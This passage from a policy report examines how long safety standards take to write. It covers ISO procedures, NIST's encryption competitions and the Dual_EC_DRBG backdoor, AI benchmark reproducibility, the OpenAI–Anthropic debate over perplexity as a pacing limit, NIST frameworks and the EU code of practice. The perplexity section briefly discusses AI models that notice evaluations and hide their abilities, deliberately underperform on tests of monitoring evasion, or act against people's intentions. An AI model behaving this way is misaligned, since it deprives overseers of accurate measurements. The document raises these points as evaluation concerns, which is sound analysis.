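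Of these remedies, a neutral deadline seems to favour rich firms least, because having the money to outlast an opponent helps little once the date is fixed. It still requires someone neutral and trusted, who may be hard to find in a field where a few companies employ so many of the experts. Farrell and Simcoe add that an explicitly random choice could make companies reluctant to adopt the result and encourage them to submit weak proposals. Choosing at random is also reasonable only if both proposals are safe, which Farrell and Simcoe take for granted by assuming in their model that either is better than no standard.

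Majority decisions stop a small group from blocking a text, but they also reduce the need to answer that group's objections. Each side then competes for votes, which favors a company with offices in dozens of countries. Office Open XML passed with more than the required two-thirds, so a high threshold is not enough protection if voters have no time to examine the text.

**Splitting off the disputed parts** has worked well for compatibility standards. When engineers could not agree on which of two modem protocols to use, they put both in the standard. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes a related approach, in which competing interests go to separate forums. This can harden the conflict. The backers of Blu-ray and HD DVD each set up their own forum, then fought for the market. In a safety standard, the disputed part is often the limit itself. A committee that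 leaves it out can quickly publish useful definitions and record-keeping rules, but a government would still have no basis for deciding when a pause should end. Publishing two alternative limits would be worse, because companies would choose the looser one.

Committees can also start before companies have much to defend. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell 1996) lists early starts among the ways to reduce delay, along with changes to patent policy and voting rules, and Simcoe's results support the idea. But a committee that starts early may guess wrong about the technology. The designers of an early internet protocol gave each address 32 bits, which proved too few. Early work also depends on universities and public laboratories, since companies have little reason to contribute before they can see a market. It is too late to avoid vested interests altogether in frontier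 AI, but a committee could still start work on dangers that no company has yet built a product around.

Recent plans for AI standards also have to balance speed with broad participation. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) propose a roadmap for standards bodies that makes faster development its second phase and broader participation its fifth. If development speeds up before participation broadens, the existing participants will settle the early standards. Their separate roadmap for governments allows 18 months for preparation and early standards, and five years for the whole programme.

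### What AI drafting tools can and cannot speed up

Language models can draft clauses, group thousands of comments and propose a reply to each. This would have been valuable for Office Open XML, where nearly six months passed between the failed vote and the Geneva meeting. On the default ISO/IEC path, these tools could save at most the 60 weeks set aside for administrative work, plus any time saved writing the first draft.

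An earlier efficiency drive at the IEC suggests that procedural reforms would save little time before the approval stage. In 1991 the IEC reported that its standards took 87 months on average. Farrell and Simcoe note that by 1994 it had cut the time for approval and publication by 60%, but the preparatory and technical stages took about as long as before. They also expect more frequent meetings to do little to speed up agreement when members are bargaining, unless the meetings make holding out noticeably more burdensome.

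AI tools could make it cheaper for a company to hold out. A company that once paid several engineers to defend its position could have a model write the objections, and in the two-firm example, firms wait longer when waiting costs less. An opponent could also submit thousands of plausible comments for almost no money. The committee could use a model to answer them, but its members would still need to decide which objections had merit.

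The same tools could help participants with little money. A consumer group that cannot spare an engineer to read thousands of pages could have a model find the clauses that affect its members and draft comments on them. This would reduce one advantage of large firms, but they could still send people to every meeting and lobby national bodies. Somebody would also have to check how the committee's own tools sort the comments. Reducing 3,500 comments to 1,000 issues means deciding which objections are the same, and a mistake could lead the committee to overlook an important one.

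Much of the remaining time goes on decisions that delegates cannot hand to a drafting tool. They have to consult ministries and companies at home, and those companies have to decide whether to accept a limit that would reduce their sales. A quicker draft may let these conversations start sooner, but it does not change how much anyone could lose. Laboratories also still have to try out each test method, however quickly a model writes it.

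## Testing whether the technical content is sound

A committee can agree on a limit quickly if nobody has to show that the limit works. But a safety standard depends on knowing what causes the harm and how to measure it. If this isn't known yet, the committee has to wait for research.

For a test method, the missing knowledge is usually about the measurement itself. Its results have to track the danger, which is called validity. They also have to agree, both when one laboratory repeats the test (repeatability) and when different laboratories run it. A comparison between laboratories measures both kinds of agreement. If repeated tests in one laboratory have a standard deviation of s_r, and laboratories differ from each other with a standard deviation of s_L, the combined spread is

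s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

and two laboratories testing the same thing will usually get results within 2.8 × s_R of each other.

Suppose a licence forbids any AI model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Repeated runs in one laboratory vary by 1.5 points, and laboratories vary by 4 points because they word the prompts differently and give the model different tools. The combined spread is 4.3 points, so two competent laboratories could report scores 12 points apart for the same model. The developer could honestly report 45% and the auditor 56%. Running the test more often in each laboratory would not help much, because most of the spread is between laboratories. Somebody would have to find the cause, write a stricter method and repeat the comparison.

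Agreement between laboratories is not evidence of validity, because they can all measure the wrong thing in the same way. Cryptography provides unusually good evidence of how long checking validity takes, because outsiders test each proposal by trying to break it and NIST has recorded the dates.

### NIST's public competitions

An encryption standard describes an algorithm that scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Nobody can prove that a practical algorithm is secure against every possible attack, so confidence in it comes from experts trying to break it and failing. NIST organises this work as a competition in which anyone may submit a design, every specification is public, and contestants have good reason to attack each other's work.

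NIST announced the first of these competitions in January 1997 to replace the Data Encryption Standard, whose 56-bit keys had become too short. Of the 21 designs submitted, 15 met the entry requirements. Cryptographers found an attack on one of them, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five in August 1999, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

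NIST began its post-quantum competition in 2016 to replace the public-key methods that computers use to exchange keys and sign documents, because a large quantum computer could break them. It received 82 designs and accepted 69. It kept 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020, and selected four in July 2022. Three of the four became the first post-quantum standards.

| | AES | First post-quantum standards |
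|---|---|---|
| Request | 2 January 1997 | 2 August 2016 |
| First full draft | 28 February 2001 | 24 August 2023 |
| Publication | 26 November 2001 | 13 August 2024 |
| First effect | 26 May 2002 | 13 August 2024 |
| Designs received | 21 | 82 |
| Designs left after each cut | 15, 5, 1 | 69, 26, 15, 4 |
| Request to publication | 4 years 11 months | 8 years |

The request is the notice in which NIST announced the work and asked for comments on the entry rules. The first full draft is the draft of the standard, although the designers of the winning algorithms had submitted complete specifications years earlier, in June 1998 for AES and November 2017 for the post-quantum standards. NIST and outside researchers then spent 28 months examining the AES candidates and 55 months examining the post-quantum ones before NIST chose the winners. After the draft standards came out, publication took nine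 months for AES and about a year for the post-quantum standards. Most of the time therefore went on examining designs that had already been specified.

### Rainbow and SIKE

In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, published an attack on Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the last round of the post-quantum competition. At Rainbow's lowest security level, the attack recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Rainbow dated from 2005, and the competition's submission deadline had passed four years and three months before the attack appeared.

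SIKE, a method for exchanging keys, lasted five months longer. Its security depended on hiding a route between two elliptic curves (curves whose points can be added together by a fixed rule). Each party also had to publish where the route sent certain points, so that both could arrive at the same key. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed that a theorem from 1997 made it possible to use those published points to check guesses about the route, which let an attacker work it out one step at a time. A single processor core needed about an hour to recover a key at the lowest security level. NIST had kept SIKE in the competition for another round of study 25 days earlier.

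A committee working under ISO's 36-month limit would have had less time. If it had accepted the project when submissions closed in November 2017, it would have had to reach the approval stage by November 2020. Both schemes were still in the competition then, and Rainbow was a finalist. The committee might still have rejected them, since Beullens had published a weaker attack on Rainbow in October 2020 and SIKE was slow, but it would have had to decide without the two later results that ruled the schemes out.

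At least two of the 15 designs that NIST kept in July 2020 therefore fell to practical attacks within about two years, although they had already survived two rounds of review. The attack on SIKE shows how hard it is to know when a review has gone on long enough, because it used a theorem older than SIKE itself, yet nobody had published a way to apply that theorem to SIKE until 2022. NIST partly protected itself against such failures by choosing schemes that rest on different mathematics. One of its three standards relies only on hash functions, which researchers have studied for decades, and in March 2025 NIST selected HQC as a backup for its main method of exchanging keys.

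Researchers continue to scrutinize standards after publication. In 2011 researchers found an attack on AES that reduces the search for a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹²⁶, which is still far beyond any computer. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten lattice problems, the mathematical basis for two of NIST's three new standards. Other researchers found an error in the algorithm after eight days.

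AI could shorten this kind of review more than it can shorten a negotiation, because breaking an algorithm takes an idea and some computing time but no government consultation. But if AI systems can find attacks that human experts missed, eight years of human scrutiny is weaker evidence that the standard is secure than it seemed when the standard came out, and NIST would have reason to re-examine its existing standards.

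### Dual_EC_DRBG

In June 2006, NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved random-number generators, without holding a competition. Computers use these generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects and intercepts communications, promoted the design. ISO had already included it in an international standard in 2005, so a consensus process with national votes had not kept it out either.

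The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is impractical. At each step, the generator computes sQ and outputs most of its x-coordinate. It then computes sP and takes the x-coordinate as the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output and calculate

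d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

which reveals the next secret number and all later output. The generator holds back only 16 bits of each x-coordinate, so the attacker has at most 65,536 possibilities to try. To anyone who does not know d, the points look ordinary.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained this in August 2007. They could not tell whether anyone had d, and NIST left the generator in place. In September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, which it removed from its draft guidance in April 2014.

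NIST then asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside advisers, to review how it develops cryptographic standards. In July 2014, the committee and its panel of experts recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers of its own and keep a clearer public record of its decisions. They said NIST could keep consulting the NSA but had to be able to judge the advice for itself and reject it if necessary.

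The six years between the warning about Dual_EC_DRBG and NIST's advice did not improve safety. In the competitions, rival teams gained by exposing weaknesses, and NIST had to answer them before choosing a winner. No rivals were competing to replace Dual_EC_DRBG, and nobody had to act on the published warning. A long review is therefore poor evidence of soundness unless independent people have tried to break the method and the standards body has to respond when they succeed. This matters for AI because the companies that best understand the models also design many of the tests, and may know of weaknesses that an outside auditor would not think to look for.

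### How far NIST has got with measuring AI

AI evaluation is at a much earlier stage than cryptography was in 1997. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The center asked for comments within 60 days on a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score automatically.

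Even the meaning of a score has to be defined. In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on one particular set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. If a model always answers the same 40 of 50 questions correctly, its accuracy on that set is exactly 80%. But if the 50 questions are a random sample of a subject, its accuracy on the whole subject could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. A regulator with a limit of 85% could not tell whether the model's accuracy on the subject was above or below it. NIST also lists missing error bars and the lack of human baselines among its open research questions.

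A benchmark score also does not show whether a model makes a person more dangerous. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (Special Publication 2400-801), where SI stands for super intelligence, addresses that question. NIST published the draft on 24 November 2026 and set a comment deadline of 22 February 2027. The 90-day comment period is 30 days longer than the one for the benchmark guide. Measured by the four dates, the work has reached its first full draft. It would produce advice on best practice, not a limit on any model.

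Uplift is the difference between what people can do with an AI system and what they can do without it. Researchers usually measure it with a randomised trial. They give one group access to the model, give the other group ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how well each group does the same task. For a dangerous subject, the task has to be a harmless stand-in, such as a laboratory procedure that someone making a weapon would also need. The trial cannot show whether success on the stand-in predicts success at the real task.

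These trials also have to be large. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the model doubles the success rate from 2% to 4%, they need more than 1,100 in each group. The smaller rates may be more realistic for a difficult and dangerous task, and each participant may need days or weeks to attempt it. The developer may release a better model before the researchers have results.

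Some of the groundwork for randomised trials in AI evaluation exists. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials and found methodological problems at every stage. Practitioners were starting to address these problems by building shared libraries of tasks and recording which test version they used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by another group, proposes five principles and 33 guidelines, borrowing from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Borrowing saves time because medical researchers worked out decades ago how to randomise participants and report results. It helps less with problems that drug trials don't have, such as a treatment that changes during the trial.

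### Benchmarks that expire before a committee finishes

Models have recently outgrown benchmarks much faster than committees finish standards. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November 2026 the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

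If a committee had adopted ARC-AGI-3 as a project on the day it launched, ISO's 36-month limit would give it until March 2029 to finish the standard. Models saturated the test in eight months. A saturated test can still show that a weak model is below a threshold, but it provides little information about the strongest models, which a regulator mainly needs to know about.

ARC-AGI-3 also shows why laboratories' results are hard to compare. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The same model's scores on the same test differed by nearly 30 points, more than twice the 12-point difference in the invented licence example.

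Standards bodies can partly get around the short lifetimes of test questions by standardising the procedure rather than the questions. A committee could specify how to write questions, keep them secret, run the test and calculate the uncertainty, while a testing institute replaced the questions every few months, much as examination boards set a new paper each year. The institute would still have to show that a score of 50% is as hard to reach on the new questions as it was on the old ones. NIST considers benchmarks most suitable for tasks that stay stable over time (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*), but dangerous uses of AI are seldom that stable.

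### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue in public about a measure that does not saturate in the same way. Both wanted a way of "pacing" AI, or controlling how fast it advances without stopping it. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* on 18 November that nobody knew what this would involve in practice. Four days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure.

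In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed comparing models by how well they predict text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Better models have a lower loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

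Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know what they would be. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed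 it.

OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the faster rate, OpenAI's models would pass through Pachocki's whole window, from 0.7 to 0.68, in less than seven weeks, while ISO members get eight weeks just to vote on a Publicly Available Specification. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports two reasons to doubt the acceleration: OpenAI admits its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely.

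Laboratories would first have to make their figures comparable. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token without making its models any better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects for this. If one laboratory splits a 1,000-character passage into 200 tokens with a loss of 0.9 each, and another splits it into 300 tokens with a loss of 0.6 each, both have a total loss of 180, or 0.18 per character, so their models predict the passage equally well. OpenAI staff replied that they could easily make this adjustment. Both laboratories would also need to use the same text, which neither had trained on, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its private code to a competitor.

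Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and thanked Pachocki for a valuable contribution. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to using it as a limit.

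The most serious is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
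|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three of Anthropic's own models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. In Kaplan's view, a low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak. This is a problem for a safety limit, because a regulator most needs to know that a permitted model is not too capable.

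Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, he thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

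The first of these objections applies to most measures. Davidmanheim agreed that a company could deliberately spoil its score on a known dataset, but thought loss was harder to game than most alternatives. Loss also helps with a concern of Pachocki's, who expects models to become better at noticing when they are being tested. Such a model could hide its abilities in an ordinary evaluation, but it has less room to do so with loss, which is computed directly from the probabilities that a pretrained model gives to existing text.

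The two companies' positions are closer than the headlines suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", though OpenAI staff said he was not making a specific proposal. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the laboratories to check the figures. They still disagree about how much weight to give loss.

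Kaplan's additions would close the largest gap, but they bring back measurement problems that take longer to solve. The capability index depends on benchmarks that keep becoming too easy for new models, and a test of whether a model can evade monitoring is only useful if the model doesn't deliberately underperform. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected to any capability limit. He argued that companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited, so he would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models.

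OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves within 12 days of each other, so laboratories can share measurements quickly when they want to. Finding out whether a given loss corresponds to a given danger will take longer. Someone would have to score models from several companies on the same unseen text, test the finished models for dangerous abilities, and let outsiders try to build a dangerous model that complies with the limit. The equivalent step took years in NIST's competitions.

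## Frameworks written by a convened group against a deadline

A government that cannot wait for a standards committee can order a framework directly. It sets a publication date in a law or an executive order and puts one office in charge of the text. The office asks outsiders what the framework should contain, publishes a draft and revises it after reading their comments. It then publishes the final version on the set date, without a vote.

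If an office can publish over a company's objections, the company loses most of the reward for holding out that Farrell and Simcoe described. It does better to make its case early or to lobby the politicians who set the date. But a fixed date also affects the content, because drafters who cannot settle a difficult limit can meet the deadline by leaving it out or asking each company to choose its own.

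### NIST's three frameworks

On 12 February 2013 President Obama gave NIST one year to write a framework for protecting power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST asked for information two weeks later and held five workshops between April and November. It circulated a discussion draft in August and opened a preliminary version for 45 days of comments in October. More than 3,000 people took part. NIST met the deadline, publishing the Cybersecurity Framework on 12 February 2014.

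A year was enough because NIST had little to invent and could draw on guidance that other people had already spent years writing. The president had ordered it to use existing voluntary standards wherever possible. The framework sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and 98 outcomes. For each outcome, it lists the passages in older documents that explain how to achieve it. One outcome reads, in full, "Data-at-rest is protected". To find out how, an engineer has to look up a control in NIST's own catalogue or a clause in ISO/IEC 27001, an information-security standard.

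Congress passed a law on 1 January 2021 that gave NIST two years to produce the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST began asking for public input in July 2021. It published a concept paper in December, a full draft in March 2022 and a second draft in August. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, and published the final version 25 days late.

This time NIST had less existing work to draw on. It took the general approach from existing work on risk management and the layout from its cybersecurity framework, with four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and 72 outcomes. It had no finished standards to cite for much of the measuring, and it listed the lack of agreed measurement methods among the difficulties. One outcome asks an organisation to demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its risk tolerance. NIST does not prescribe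 the tolerance, so two laboratories could both follow the framework and release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

The generative AI profile, a supplement for systems that produce text, images and other content, was the quickest of the three. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 allowed 270 days, and NIST published the profile on the 270th. NIST could reuse the categories of the AI framework, and had begun some of the preparation the summer before the order, when it set up a public working group on generative AI with about 2,500 members. The draft had 13 risks and more than 400 suggested actions, and the final version had 12 risks and just over 200 actions. One of these actions is for organisations to set minimum performance thresholds and review them before deployment, but the profile does not specify what the thresholds should be.

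| | Cybersecurity Framework | AI Risk Management Framework | Generative AI profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 12 February 2013 | 1 January 2021 | 30 October 2023 |
| First full draft | 22 October 2013 | 17 March 2022 | 29 April 2024 |
| Publication | 12 February 2014 | 26 January 2023 | 26 July 2024 |
| First effect | 11 May 2017 | by 1 January 2026 | by 1 January 2026 |
| Request to publication | 12 months | 25 months | 9 months |

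All three documents are voluntary, so it is hard to say when they first had an effect. President Trump required federal agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework in May 2017, more than three years after its publication. Under a Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation has a defence if it substantially follows the generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Both AI documents therefore had some legal effect by that date.

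NIST was quickest when it could add to a framework of its own, and slowest when it had to organise a field with few agreed methods. This pattern makes sense, but three cases cannot establish a rule. None of the three required the kind of experiments that took up most of the time in NIST's cryptography competitions.

### The EU code of practice

The EU used a similar method for a document with more legal weight. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough that it could cause large-scale harm. The code of practice spells out how to meet those duties, and the act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for completing it. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, when the duties began to apply, the European Commission could write common rules itself, so companies that disliked the draft could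 not count on having no rules.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, called for participants on 30 July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September, and the office received almost 430 submissions to a separate consultation. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants joined four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and how companies should govern it. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. Participants could comment at online meetings or in writing, but they did not vote.

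The drafting rounds were short. The chairs published the first draft on 14 November and asked for written comments by 28 November, according to the opening statement of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They received 354 comments, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and finished the next draft three weeks later. Participants then had 27 days to respond, over Christmas and New Year.

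| Text | Planned date | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | week of 4 November 2024 | 14 November 2024 | about 1 week |
| Third draft | week of 17 February 2025 | 11 March 2025 | about 3 weeks |
| Final code | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | about 10 weeks |

The delays grew as the text came closer to having practical effects. The final code was published just over three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, which left companies little time to read it, let alone change how they worked. Despite the delays, the code was published just over 11 months after the call for participants, and the duties began to apply a year after the call.

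#### What the code requires

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

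According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), those companies must work out what systemic risks could follow from their model's particular capabilities, and must always assess four risks that the code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Much of this came from the companies' existing practice. Several had already published policies that name levels of capability at which they would add safeguards or stop. Pistillo (2025) observed in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that the framework required by the code's second draft contained essentially the core elements of those policies. The chairs could therefore start from policies the companies had tried, but they also inherited the policies' weaknesses. Pistillo reports criticism that the companies defined their levels too loosely. For example, reasonable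 people could disagree about when a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making a weapon.

The final code is more specific about procedure than any of the NIST frameworks. A company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model may be involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. An auditor can check whether the company met these deadlines. But each company still defines its own risk tiers and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, so the code lacks the common limit that a pause or a licence would need.

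#### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the code on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list. These three still have to obey the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way.

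The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 for models that came onto the market after the duties took effect. Older models have until August 2027. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the code is voluntary, the Commission enforces the act itself.

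Researchers disagree about how much protection companies get from signing the code. *Regulating AI Agents* and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) state that following the code brings a presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that comes with a harmonised standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) disputes this. The act lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but reserves the presumption for harmonised standards that the EU has published in its Official Journal. The narrower reading fits the wording of the act better. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Their finding helps a company in a dispute, but leaves the Commission freer to disagree than a presumption of conformity would.

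#### Dilution and unequal access

Critics accused the drafters of weakening the code from one version to the next. The December 2024 draft required companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The March 2025 draft made that assessment optional, and discrimination is not among the four named risks in the final text. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to harms already affecting vulnerable people, and finds that the final list barely mentions fundamental rights.

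The chairs maintained in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had refined the commitments and kept the objectives. One practical argument for the shorter list is that companies would find the broader harms harder to predict and cost. But it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the deadline and how much from lobbying. A few days before the March draft, Kutterer and Karathanasis wrote in *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025) that conflicting interests and growing political pressure were overshadowing the debate.

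Meta had the opposite complaint, that the code went further than the act. But according to the code's text, quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, it offers guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones". Lawyers at another firm, William Fry, thought the final version still left key questions unanswered, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

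The dispute about access concerned workshops that the chairs held with model providers alone. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that these gave the largest companies a privileged position. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that providers would have to follow the code. It promised all participants minutes, but only high-level ones, and the discussions took place under the Chatham House rule, which forbids anyone to reveal who said what. A consumer group could therefore learn that providers objected to a measure without learning which company objected or hearing its evidence. Rich companies have an advantage in ISO committees too, but national delegations vote in those committees.

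#### The interpretation left for later

On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. This commitment, one of ten in the safety chapter, covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Companies must allocate four kinds of responsibility: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that they do so properly. They must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

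The report focuses on the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets them using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, related laws and the purpose of the measure. It then compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a detailed checklist.

The need for a report does not prove that the drafting was careless, since lawyers also write commentaries on carefully negotiated texts. The report's subject is more telling, because the chairs could draw on other industries' decades of experience in dividing responsibility for risk. If companies still needed a checklist for this, they will probably need much more help in deciding what level of risk from a new model is acceptable. The checklist also arrived nearly three months after the Commission could start imposing fines, so for companies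 that needed it, the code became usable later than its publication date suggests.

### Zero drafts

In March 2025, NIST also announced its Zero Drafts project, which uses the convened-group method to write a thorough first draft and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The body still has to reach consensus, but NIST hopes that starting from a draft will speed up the work and that the process will bring in people who would never join a standards committee.

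NIST publishes an outline for each topic, collects comments, then writes, revises and submits a draft. It offered four topics and chose two: documentation for AI models and datasets, and methods for testing and evaluating AI. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the approach in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025).

By the end of July 2026, neither the text on documentation nor the one on testing had reached a standards body. NIST had just released its first full draft on documentation, about 16 months after announcing the project. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments, after which NIST planned at least one more revision. The text on testing was still an outline. In the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, treated it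 as an open question whether the process would produce standards faster.

The testing project also became less ambitious. It originally covered "methods and metrics" for testing AI, according to ANSI (2025). NIST now plans a general framework in which organisations define their own requirements, and which will not focus on specific methods. NIST says it adjusted its topics partly to avoid overlapping with existing projects, which is sensible, but the framework will be of limited use to a regulator who needs two laboratories to get the same score.

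Even for documentation, drafters must decide how much to require. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), NIST first asked reviewers about the templates, including which parts should be compulsory, recommended or merely informative. A standards committee will have to settle this again by vote, because NIST expects the text to change during formal standardisation.

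The effect on the total time could be small. Suppose NIST submits the documentation text to ISO at the start of 2027. ISO's default path takes 98 weeks, so the standard would come out in November 2028. That is about three years and eight months after the project began, close to the 3.6-year average ISO reported for 2002. On the 26-week path, which requires countries to accept the text without technical changes, the standard could come out in July 2027. The project can save a lot of time only if the early comment process resolves objections that countries would otherwise raise later. Neither text has yet reached the stage that would test this.

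### AI safety institutes as authors

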